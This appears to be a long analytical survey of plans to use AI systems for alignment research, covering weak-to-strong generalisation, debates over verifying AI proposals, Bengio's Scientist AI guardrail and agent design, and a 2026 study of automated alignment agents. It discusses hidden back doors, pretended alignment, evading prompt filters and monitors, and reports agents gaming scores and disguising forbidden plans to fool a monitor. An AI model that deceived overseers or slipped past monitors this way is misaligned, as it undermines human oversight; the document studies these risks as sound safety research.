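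OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, saying that its existing methods would not work on a superintelligence because they relied on people being able to supervise it. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast computing power to align superintelligence step by step. Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the new Superalignment team. They gave themselves four years, and the company promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike discussed the plan to make the automated researcher trustworthy and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

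The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that a human-level alignment researcher is already an AGI, so the plan has to align an AGI before it can start. Leike replied that people only had to align the next generation of systems, which he considered much easier than aligning a vastly smarter system directly, and then repeat the process. The plan therefore depends on getting the first few steps right. In 2025 Anthropic, another AI company, wrote about the same stage that alignment work gets much easier if the first very capable models are well aligned. If those models are inclined to sabotage the work, developers will either lose the use of their best tools or trust them and fail to notice the damage.

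A later post, *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, argues that companies with such plans are admitting they can't solve the problem themselves and are relying on a technique nobody has ever used. The second point matters more, because a team that has never used the technique will not know what its failures look like. The first is not a strong objection, since people often use tools to do what they can't do unaided.

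The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled its promise of computing power. These events are little evidence about whether the technical plan could work, and Leike went on to lead research on automated alignment researchers at Anthropic. But they weaken his argument about moving chips to safety work, because the company must still be willing to move them even if automation makes the transfer easy.

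### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Before it disbanded, the team ran an experiment on how people might supervise a system more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task, and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. They measured success as

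performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels. If the small model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would score 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training, so that imperfect labels might be enough to show it which of its abilities to use.

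"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 trained on answers from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct answers. With an added training term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80 per cent and performed about as well as GPT-3.5. In chess puzzles, the best method trained a series of increasingly large models, each on answers from the one before.

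The results were much worse on reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of a chatbot's replies people will prefer. This task is probably the closest of the three to judging a research proposal. No method worked well in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly on superhuman models.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges two ways in which its set-up may make the problem look too easy. A superhuman model will know human behaviour very well, so it may find it easy to imitate its supervisors' mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have had little practice at imitating the mistakes of the small models that supervised it. GPT-4 had also read text in which people did these tasks well, while a superhuman model may never have seen an example of superhuman work. The experiment tested whether a student could overcome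 its teacher's honest errors. It did not include a student that knew the right answer but preferred to give a wrong one, a case that matters for an oracle-first plan.

Weak-to-strong training also fitted poorly with Leike's earlier views. In December 2022 he wrote that developers who rely on generalisation without evaluating what their systems do are "flying blind". A year later, in a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he considered how to combine weak-to-strong training with methods that help people evaluate AI work. His group at Anthropic has kept studying both, and by 2026 companies were testing automated researchers on alignment problems.

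### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's plan depends on alignment research being easier for people to judge than to do. He argued that this is true of work in most fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. His best example from research was an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject.

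The figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also does not show that the committees were right, because they may have shared blind spots. Leike conceded that funding agencies struggle to tell good research from bad, and that reviewers would find it much harder to judge work designed to deceive them.

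The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied under Leike's first post that the plan ignored its main problem, which is that training a system to produce proposals that look good to reviewers also trains it to produce proposals that fool them. He thought checking was easy in mathematics and physics because those fields define precisely what they study, which alignment cannot yet do.

Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that picked a promising document at random would almost never pick a correct one. The commenter guessed that the number of convincing documents would fall from 2³⁰⁰ for a quick check during training to 2¹⁵⁰ if Christiano studied each one for five years. On these guesses, only one convincing proposal in 2⁵⁰ would be correct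 even after the longer study, so even a very good reviewer may not be able to pick out the correct proposals.

Christiano answered that the counting argument would apply equally to proposals by people, and people do produce good research. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to capable humans without a conscience. They would find it easier to cheat if the review were short, but if it were long and well-informed critics were looking for holes, they would soon find it easier to do good work. Wentworth replied that human researchers know how they arrived at an idea and can trust the process as well as the result. Another commenter added that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking correct when they are not.

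*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* makes a similar distinction between checking a result (output-focused verification) and checking how somebody produced it (process-focused verification). Much of scientists' confidence in one another's work depends on knowing the process, and a team cannot have the same confidence in an AI whose reasoning it doesn't understand. One commenter proposed avoiding the problem by training a model only to imitate human alignment research, with no reward for convincing anybody. Hubinger's group later suggested something close to this. The approach avoids the danger of a persuasive author, but it introduces the danger that the model will predict the wrong author's work.

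In the same discussion, Leike said that the strong claim, that people can reliably reject every bad proposal, was probably false. His weaker claim was that people with AI assistants can judge proposals better than a similarly capable AI, also with help, can write them. He added that a team can throw away many good proposals as long as it never accepts a bad one.

Reviewers need to be very accurate when most proposals are wrong. If one proposal in 100 is correct, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, only one accepted proposal in 12 is correct. To be 99 per cent sure that an accepted proposal is correct, they would have to accept no more than about one in every 11,000 wrong proposals. They could fail to reach that accuracy even if checking a proposal were a hundred times easier than writing one.

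Leike also replied that if people can't evaluate alignment research, then a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else, and human research would be hopeless too. A commenter thought people were more likely to accept a bad solution than to reject a good one, and gave the encryption standard AES as an example. By the commenter's rough guess, cryptographers put about ten times as much effort into learning to recognise a good cipher as into designing AES, and they still can't prove that it is secure.

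Yudkowsky went further, arguing that no output strong enough to save the world could be simple enough to check. According to Christiano, he also believed that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would already be trying to kill people. Christiano was unconvinced, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected it to be very hard to get an AI to understand human language, which it had not been. But Christiano gave only roughly even odds that AI systems would make progress on alignment before they surpassed people at improving AI.

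### Two test cases

The two sides may be thinking of different kinds of research. Suppose first that the program a team uses to train its agent gives wrong results in some cases, and three of the team's 500 automatic tests fail. An AI changes 12 lines of code, and all 500 tests pass.

Leike is clearly right here about ordinary mistakes. Finding the cause might have taken days, while running the tests takes minutes. He also says in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that confirming a bug a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. The AI might have written code that passes those tests without solving the problem, but the team can add tests that the AI has not seen.

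A deceptive AI is harder to catch. It could add a back door that opens only when the program receives a particular 64-bit number. At a billion tries a second, a team would need about 585 years to test every number, so it would have to find the back door by reading the code. That is practical for 12 lines and much less so for a million. Leike gave a subtler example, in which an AI plants a back door in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. He also conceded that if a team is afraid to run the code before reviewing it, rewriting it might be easier than looking for a hidden flaw.

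Suppose the AI offers a theory of which values generalise. According to the theory, an agent trained in a certain way will still care about people's welfare after it becomes far more powerful than they are. A team would want a theory like this before any handover. The team could check the reasoning for contradictions, train 100 small agents by the recommended method and find that all of them behaved as predicted.

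But another possible theory is that these agents behave well only while people can still correct them, and it would predict the same 100 results. The two theories make different predictions only about an agent that people can no longer correct, and to test those directly the team would have to carry out the handover. In a 2025 discussion of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, one commenter argued that people cannot verify a clever method by testing it on AIs too weak to kill them if it failed. Another replied that alignment was easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. The reply fits the small agents well, but the theory matters most for the handover, where nobody could correct a failure.

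Checking this theory may still be easier than inventing it, since the team could read it in a week. But with current methods they could not tell whether it was true, so Wentworth and Yudkowsky have the stronger argument here. A human author would face the same difficulty, and knowing her motives would protect the team against deception but not error. The best prospect is probably better tools for examining a model's internal workings, which might show whether the small agents had the intended values or had merely learned that people could correct them. Checking that part of the theory would then be more like checking the bug fix. As *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out, some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and a team could give an AI the easier parts first.

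### Starting with a superintelligence that may be misaligned

Leike and Hubinger's group both wanted help from systems that were not yet dangerous. In 2022 Tor Økland Barstad, a self-described hobbyist, considered what people could do if it was too late for that. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* he imagines that AI has gone quickly from clumsy to superintelligent. The system gives excellent, apparently honest answers, but nobody understands how it works, and it may only be pretending to be aligned. *Bootstrapped Alignment*, an earlier post that he cites, had described using one system to help align another.

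Barstad orders the possible uses of such a system from safe to dangerous. They range from asking it whether three times three is nine, and accepting only yes or no, to connecting it to the internet or building complex machinery from its instructions. He suggests starting near the safe end and using each result to make the next step less risky.

One early step would be to have the system rewrite its code to be easier for people to read, with a proof that the new version behaves exactly like the old one. People and other AI systems would look for counterexamples to the rules the proof relies on. To find bugs, the system might be allowed only to highlight a passage or supply an input that produces a wrong output, which would leave it no room to argue.

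His most interesting idea is to ask for a tool instead of an answer. People who ask for the design of a machine have to trust that design, but if they ask for a program that simulates machines, they can read its code and test it on existing machines. They could also ask for a narrow program that reviews code and test it on examples with planted faults. Getting such programs from several differently built AI systems and comparing the results would make it harder for the systems to collude.

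This approach improves on asking a superintelligence for a complete agent design, because people can test a general tool on cases where they already know the answer. The tool could still work on every known case and fail on the one that matters, as with the back door in the bug fix. The approach helps least with the theory of values, since nobody has an example of an agent that stayed loyal after people lost the power to correct it. Barstad did not claim to know whether his steps would lead all the way to an aligned system.

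## 2025 and 2026: Bengio's Scientist AI, from predictor to guardrail to agent

Barstad wanted safe help from a superintelligence that might already be hostile, whereas Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to train a system that has no goals. His *Scientist AI* would learn to estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, and would answer questions with probabilities. LawZero, the non-profit where he is scientific director, is trying to build it. This is the most developed oracle-first plan so far, because it covers how to train the oracle, check its answers and get from the oracle to an agent. The step from oracle to agent is the newest part of the plan and has the least evidence behind it.

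Bengio and colleagues introduced Scientist AI in February 2025 and proposed three uses for it. It could help human scientists, act as a guardrail that checks other AIs' proposed actions, and help people build superintelligence more safely. Much of their argument was about why it would not become an agent by itself.

### Keeping the predictor from becoming an agent

Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Such a system can raise its reward by changing the world. Scientist AI would train on fixed data with a fixed objective, and it could improve its score only by changing its own internal parameters. The effects of its answers on the world would not change its score.

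Isolation is not enough to keep a system from being an agent, because developers can also produce an agent by reinforcement learning inside a simulation. Bengio's group said Scientist AI would differ from such an agent in other ways. It would keep many competing theories, each with a probability, instead of settling on one best way to act, and it would answer every kind of question, not only questions about how to reach a goal. But they admitted that users who ask it for plans could bring the risk back. Picking the plans most likely to succeed is much like maximising a reward, and if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the chosen plan may exploit a loophole in them. An oracle-first team needs this kind of plan, because the design of an aligned agent is a plan for reaching a hard goal.

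A predictor could also influence events if a question had several equally correct answers, because a hidden process might choose among them by their effects. A question can have several correct answers when it assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both together divided by the probability of X, which gives zero divided by zero if X is impossible. For example, if a user asks how dangerous an agent would be if it always obeyed its operators and had just disobeyed them, any number is consistent with the rules of probability. The group would reject such questions, and might also reject questions with very improbable assumptions, since small errors can then badly distort the answer. This could exclude some prompts that Hubinger's group had considered, such as one describing a nuclear war that spared the alignment researchers.

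If an answer might change the outcome, users could ask about a world in which the answer has no effect, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. This borrows the idea of the counterfactual oracle but doesn't require actually erasing answers. A second copy of the system would then estimate whether publishing the answer would do harm.

The system would also retain nothing between questions. In 2025 the group wanted to avoid feeding its answers back into it in a loop, which would make it an agent, at least when people used it purely as a predictor. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from clues in a question, so the group suggested keeping any reference to the AI itself out of the questions. That will be hard for a team that wants advice on turning the same AI into an agent.

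Paul Christiano had worried that one of the theories such a system finds could contain hidden goals. Bengio's group replied that a theory's starting probability halves with each extra bit of length, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make it 1,024 times less likely. They added that any computing power used for scheming would leave less for accurate prediction, though they wanted more research. Their argument about length assumes that hidden goals make a theory much longer. But the data describe many people pursuing goals, so a good theory needs a general account of planning anyway, and a hidden goal might then add only a few bits.

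### Separating facts from claims

In July 2026 the group tried to turn these precautions into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which begins with the training data. An ordinary language model's answers resemble what some author would write. Scientist AI would instead learn from *contextualised* data, in which every record is either factual or a *communication act*. A factual record reports a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data would record only that the website made the claim.

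To predict such records well, the system has to explain why people make the claims they do. A component called the *Explainer* proposes possible reasons, which must always include that the claim is true. The predictor gives that possibility a probability, which has to fit with the rest of the data. The predictor should therefore learn to answer factual questions even about politics or psychology, where most of the data is what people have said.

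This would help with the problem that troubled Hubinger's group, that a predictor might write what a hostile AI would write. The system would treat a brilliant document about alignment as evidence only that somebody produced it, and a team could ask separately how likely the method it describes is to work. But the system would have learned what a factual statement is mainly from mathematics, programs and measurements, and would have to apply that to subjects where little has been verified. Bengio and colleagues treat its ability to do so as an assumption that developers should test, for example by checking that rewording a question doesn't change the answer.

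Bengio discussed the same problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He expected a system to give probabilities far from 0 and 1 when a question was beyond its competence. The system could also fail less visibly, by presenting the opinion of most experts as fact. An oracle-first team would be particularly exposed to this failure, because alignment has few established facts and many opinions.

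The group calls the system honest if its answers follow from its data and starting assumptions and do not depend on what people will do with the answers, so an honest answer can still be wrong. The system's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating them on all the data.

### Training that ignores what answers bring about

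The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Without this rule, in Bengio's extreme example, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts far into the future could do well by making the world easier to predict, and a world without people would be much easier to predict.

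The system is still allowed to learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers are also allowed to record what happened after an answer and add it to the data for a later version. But they are not allowed to choose between two versions based on how well each did after release, which a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to do.

The formal definition uses symmetries, which are ways of relabelling future events that leave the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling, it is as likely to turn predictor A into predictor B as to turn the relabelled A into the relabelled B. Training that favoured predictors for bringing about heads would not be consequence-invariant.

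Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. To steer the marker to +5, for example, a predictor would have to lean towards "right" whenever the marker was below +5 and towards "left" whenever it was above. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between left and right can't do this, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. But it can pull the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

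The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the group calls critical but does not analyse. They require the symmetry only of the training process, so a finished predictor may still make lopsided mistakes by accident. Their safety theorem concerns how often such mistakes would combine into something dangerous.

### The guardrail's threshold

Before releasing an answer, the program around the predictor asks it how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if nothing does. It compares the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The program withholds the answer if

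log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people choose. Suppose the harm has a 1 per cent chance anyway and a 2 per cent chance if the answer goes out. The log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the answer and a threshold of 1 lets it through.

Because the rule measures added risk, it permits larger absolute increases when the situation is already bad. If a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance without the answer, a threshold of 0.1 allows an answer that raises it to more than 21 per cent. The rule also treats silence as the cautious choice, but silence may be risky too for a team whose rival is about to launch a dangerous agent.

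Small increases can add up. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds, every one would be below a threshold of 0.1, but together they would raise a 1 per cent risk to 60 per cent. The group therefore sets another limit, *A*, on the risk added by the whole series of answers. The threshold for single answers does not guarantee that the series stays within this limit, so developers have to check or assume that it does for each use.

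### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if its answers, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than *A*. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces one. It sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every point in training,

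chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common within any band, then the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. The proof is short because it only adds up the shares over the bands. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder, and the group says that neither can be computed directly in practice.

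They expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider take many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of previously well users. Suppose this takes 100 wrongly approved messages to each of 100 users, and each mistake has a 1 per cent chance. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The group offers this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the mistakes can share a cause. A predictor with a false theory of how emotional dependence develops might approve all 10,000 messages. The group also accepts that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the training objective barely penalises the errors that matter.

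They expect *C* to be small because of consequence invariance. If the training signal doesn't depend on the effects of the predictor's answers, training does not directly select for dangerous predictors. It could still select for them by accident, if a feature that improves a network's score is also correlated with danger. Researchers could test the argument about *R* by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute the argument, but finding none would not prove it.

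The group offers a simpler argument for readers who do not accept the one about *C*. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it ends up about as safe as an ideal reasoner behind the same guardrail. This argument does not cover the intermediate versions produced during training.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only danger that arises inside the predictor. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, questions designed to fool the system, interactions between several predictors, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

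The theorem's exclusion of honest mistakes matters a great deal to an oracle-first team. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so a predictor that misses a hazard still counts as safe if the data contained no evidence of it. The design also assumes that the causes at work in the future already operated in the past. That assumption is reasonable for the laws of physics, but nobody has data on a superintelligent agent that people can no longer correct.

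The team described earlier, which trained 100 small agents, could not tell whether the agents had good values or behaved well only while people could correct them. An ideal predictor would divide its probability between these two theories, in proportions that depended largely on its starting assumptions. It might report 70 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other, which would at least give the team a reason not to hand over authority.

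The predictor could also help the team choose its next experiment. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how to score experiments by *information gain*, which is how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. People would carry out the chosen experiment and add the results to the data. Training 100 more small agents in the same way would provide almost no information, since both theories predict the same result. Trying to convince an agent that nobody could correct it any longer would provide much more, if the agent did not see through the deception.

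### From guardrail to agent

In 2025 the group mainly wanted to keep agency out of its AI, but it also argued that people might one day need an agentic superintelligence to defend humanity against a rogue system. Hostile actors could make a rogue system by converting a non-agentic AI, which by this argument could include a predictor like the group's own. Treaties and regulation could reduce this risk but not remove it. The group also suggested that a Scientist AI "turned into an agent" would be a good starting point for stronger guarantees than a guardrail alone could give.

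By May 2026 the suggestion had become the next step in Bengio's research programme. He told 80,000 Hours that after the guardrail he wanted to design an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees. He said he could have explained the plan better, since he had concentrated on non-agentic predictors while the world was demanding agents. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled critics objecting that an oracle of this kind would be too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now intended to take advantage of how easy the conversion was while keeping the safety properties.

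The conversion works by asking the predictor about actions. Bengio's example is to ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. With a separate limit on harm, the procedure is:

1. Propose a set of possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to reach the user's goal, and how likely it is to cause harm.
3. Discard every action whose predicted harm is at or above a threshold τ.
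4. Take the remaining action with the highest predicted success, or do nothing if none remains.

In symbols, the agent chooses

a* = the action a with the highest P(success | a), among those with P(harm | a) < τ.

The separate harm threshold can change which action the system chooses. Suppose one action has a 95 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of harm, while another has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of harm. If success and harm are independent, the first action succeeds without causing harm with probability 0.855, and the second with probability 0.693. A system that compared only these combined probabilities would choose the first action, which is riskier. With a harm threshold of 2 per cent, it would choose the second.

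This conversion step differs from the one in the 2025 plan, in which researchers would ask the predictor whether a safe agentic superintelligence was possible and how to build it. Here the predictor itself supplies the agent's judgement, so nobody has to trust a design for a new system. People could inspect the program code that sets the goals and the threshold. But the safety theorem covers only how training chooses predictors, not how the agent would choose actions for their predicted consequences.

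### What a search does to the guardrail

Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000. That might be acceptable for a system that proposes one action at a time, but an agent with a hard task may consider a great many. If its search includes 10,000 harmful candidates and the guardrail's errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99995.

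On average, ten would pass.

Whether the agent then takes one of the harmful actions that the guardrail passed by mistake depends on its other options. If the search also finds 10,000 harmless actions, the guardrail passes them all, and the harmful ones are no better at reaching the goal, the agent will choose a harmful action only about once in 1,000 times. If harmful shortcuts work better, it will nearly always choose one. If no harmless action would reach the goal, the only promising options left may be harmful ones. Bengio's group described this loophole problem in 2025. It is likely to arise with a pivotal act, since a plan powerful enough to stop every rival may be hard to find within strict safety rules.

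To keep the chance of passing any of 10,000 harmful candidates at 1 per cent, a guardrail with independent errors could pass no more than about one harmful action in a million. In practice the errors would not be independent. If the 10,000 candidates were variations on 100 basic ideas, and the guardrail always judged variations alike, the chance for a guardrail that passed one harmful action in a thousand would fall from near certainty to about 10 per cent. But a more capable agent would think of more ideas, so a fixed guardrail would protect people less as the agent improved.

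The example also shows why the argument for the predictor may not carry over to an agent. Serious harm from a question-answering system may take thousands of mistakes that fit together, but an agent with real power might cause it after a single guardrail failure, such as approving the launch of a flawed successor. This can happen even if the predictor isn't dangerous, because the search can find an ordinary predictor's rare mistakes.

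Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in defining harm. They write that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say theirs need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. In an agent, however, the search would put the definition under optimisation pressure.

Bengio replies that he does not need a formal definition of harm, unlike the designers of systems that must prove each action safe. People would describe the harm in ordinary language, and the guardrail would allow for several interpretations of that description, as in the 2025 proposal. This protects against ambiguity, but not against harms that none of the interpretations cover.

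### One network for acting and checking

Bengio accepts that a clever *policy*, the part of an agent that chooses actions, can learn to get past a guardrail, because neural networks always make some mistakes. He considers the situation hopeless if somebody trains a policy specifically to defeat the guardrail. He would therefore train the policy and guardrail together as a single network, which would answer questions about both which actions to take and whether they would cause harm. This training would aim to stop the policy from exploiting areas where the guardrail was unreliable. The network would also estimate how far to trust each of its answers, and reject an action when it could not trust its estimate of the harm.

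Abstention could help a great deal. If the network recognises as uncertain 99 per cent of the harmful actions that it would otherwise have passed, only one harmful action in 100,000 gets through, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 passes falls from near certainty to about 10 per cent. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. The remaining errors are those where the network is confident and wrong, and a longer search finds more of them. Abstention also has a drawback. The network will probably be least sure about new and ambitious actions, so an agent built to stabilise the world might reject every plan that could do it.

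Training the two together removes the incentive to fool a separate guardrail, but it also removes an independent check. If the network models a drug's mechanism incorrectly, that error may lead it both to overestimate the benefit and to underestimate the side effects. Its uncertainty estimate may miss the error too, because it comes from the same network.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the agent would have the same mathematical guarantee as the predictor: an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a network with random parameters could reach only by extraordinary luck. He argued that harmful behaviour would require large departures from the ideal predictor, and that training would penalise these. The theorem in the paper that followed in July covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues put the design of agents outside the paper's scope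 and list a safety case for them as future work.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A result from cryptography gives another reason to doubt a guardrail outside the system it checks. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient prompt filter can work. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not, so the filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. The researchers also identified a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is intractable, and concluded that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

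This counts against using a small Scientist AI to check a larger, untrusted agent, because the agent could disguise its messages in a similar way. Abstention would not solve the problem, since the disguised message would not look uncertain. Bengio thinks a guardrail may need less computing power than the agent it checks, because it specialises in predicting harm. But he warned that a monitor less capable than an agent could miss a loophole that the agent finds. The theorem shows only that some models and prompts defeat every efficient filter, so a small guardrail could still catch many ordinary mistakes by an agent that was hiding nothing.

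A network that checks its own actions largely avoids this difficulty, since the part that judges has the same computing power as the part that acts. The result gives some support to Bengio's move from a separate guardrail to a single system. But much of the original appeal of Scientist AI as a guardrail was that a system without goals would judge the actions of a system that had them. With the combined agent, people would have to trust one network both to act and to judge its own actions.

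### What LawZero can show, and when

LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on contextualised data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to continue training larger existing models with the new objective and measure whether deception falls during training. The mathematical guarantee would not apply to these larger models, because it requires training from scratch, but Bengio thinks they would probably be safe enough for early use as guardrails.

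It has been difficult to measure whether training with the new objective makes models less capable. Bengio said that most of the open models his group had tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, which suggests that their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores after training with the new objective may therefore not be caused by the objective.

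Bengio expects the guardrail to come first and thinks the agent may take years. A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars. When he spoke, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating for more from governments. He thinks companies would adopt a safe system if it were also competitive, and that explicit reasoning might make Scientist AI more capable than ordinary models. Wiblin was sceptical that it would be more capable, since companies would presumably have invested more in the approach if so. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their current methods.

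In the meantime, an early guardrail might have some value because it was built differently from the agent it monitored. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. A less capable monitor with a different kind of training might miss more but be less likely to share the agent's aims. Bengio agreed, and was especially worried about AI research. He asked companies not to let an untrusted AI design the next generation, because it might insert hidden back doors. An honest predictor could help people check such a design even if nobody ever turned it into an agent.

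Bengio stressed that the people in control of the AI could still misuse it. He told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship was probably now more likely than an unintended loss of control, because he could see a technical way to prevent loss of control. Someone could also remove the guardrail, or tell the system to fend for itself. He wants a coalition of countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. Under such an agreement, no government or company could decide alone what goal to give the agent or how much predicted harm to allow.

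## 2025 and 2026: what AI alignment researchers have achieved, and how far companies have handed over

While Bengio's group worked on a predictor without goals, AI companies began giving alignment research to agents. These agents do more than answer questions, since they also search the literature, write code and train other models. Two studies from the summer of 2026 measured the quality of the agents' research. In November, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, described how far the leading companies had handed their own work over to AI.

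### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. Researchers can already measure all ten with public tests.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user |
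| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in a disguised form |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when a user presses it |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
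| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper, and an AI monitor would check the code against the rules, which forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model or training on the tests. The agent would then train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program would score the result. The agents could read one another's results and reuse one another's code.

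The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covers on each test:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model answers honestly 60 per cent of the time and training raises this to 70, the method has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third test would therefore score zero.

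For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on an extra test that no agent had seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but they were partial. When Chen and colleagues used sycophancy to find out which parts of their set-up mattered, the complete set-up closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap. When the agents had only one test to optimise, their methods did not generalise.

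Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In the others, the agent imitated the format of a test in its training data, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported method. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring may have worked because the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

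### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for the same tests. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

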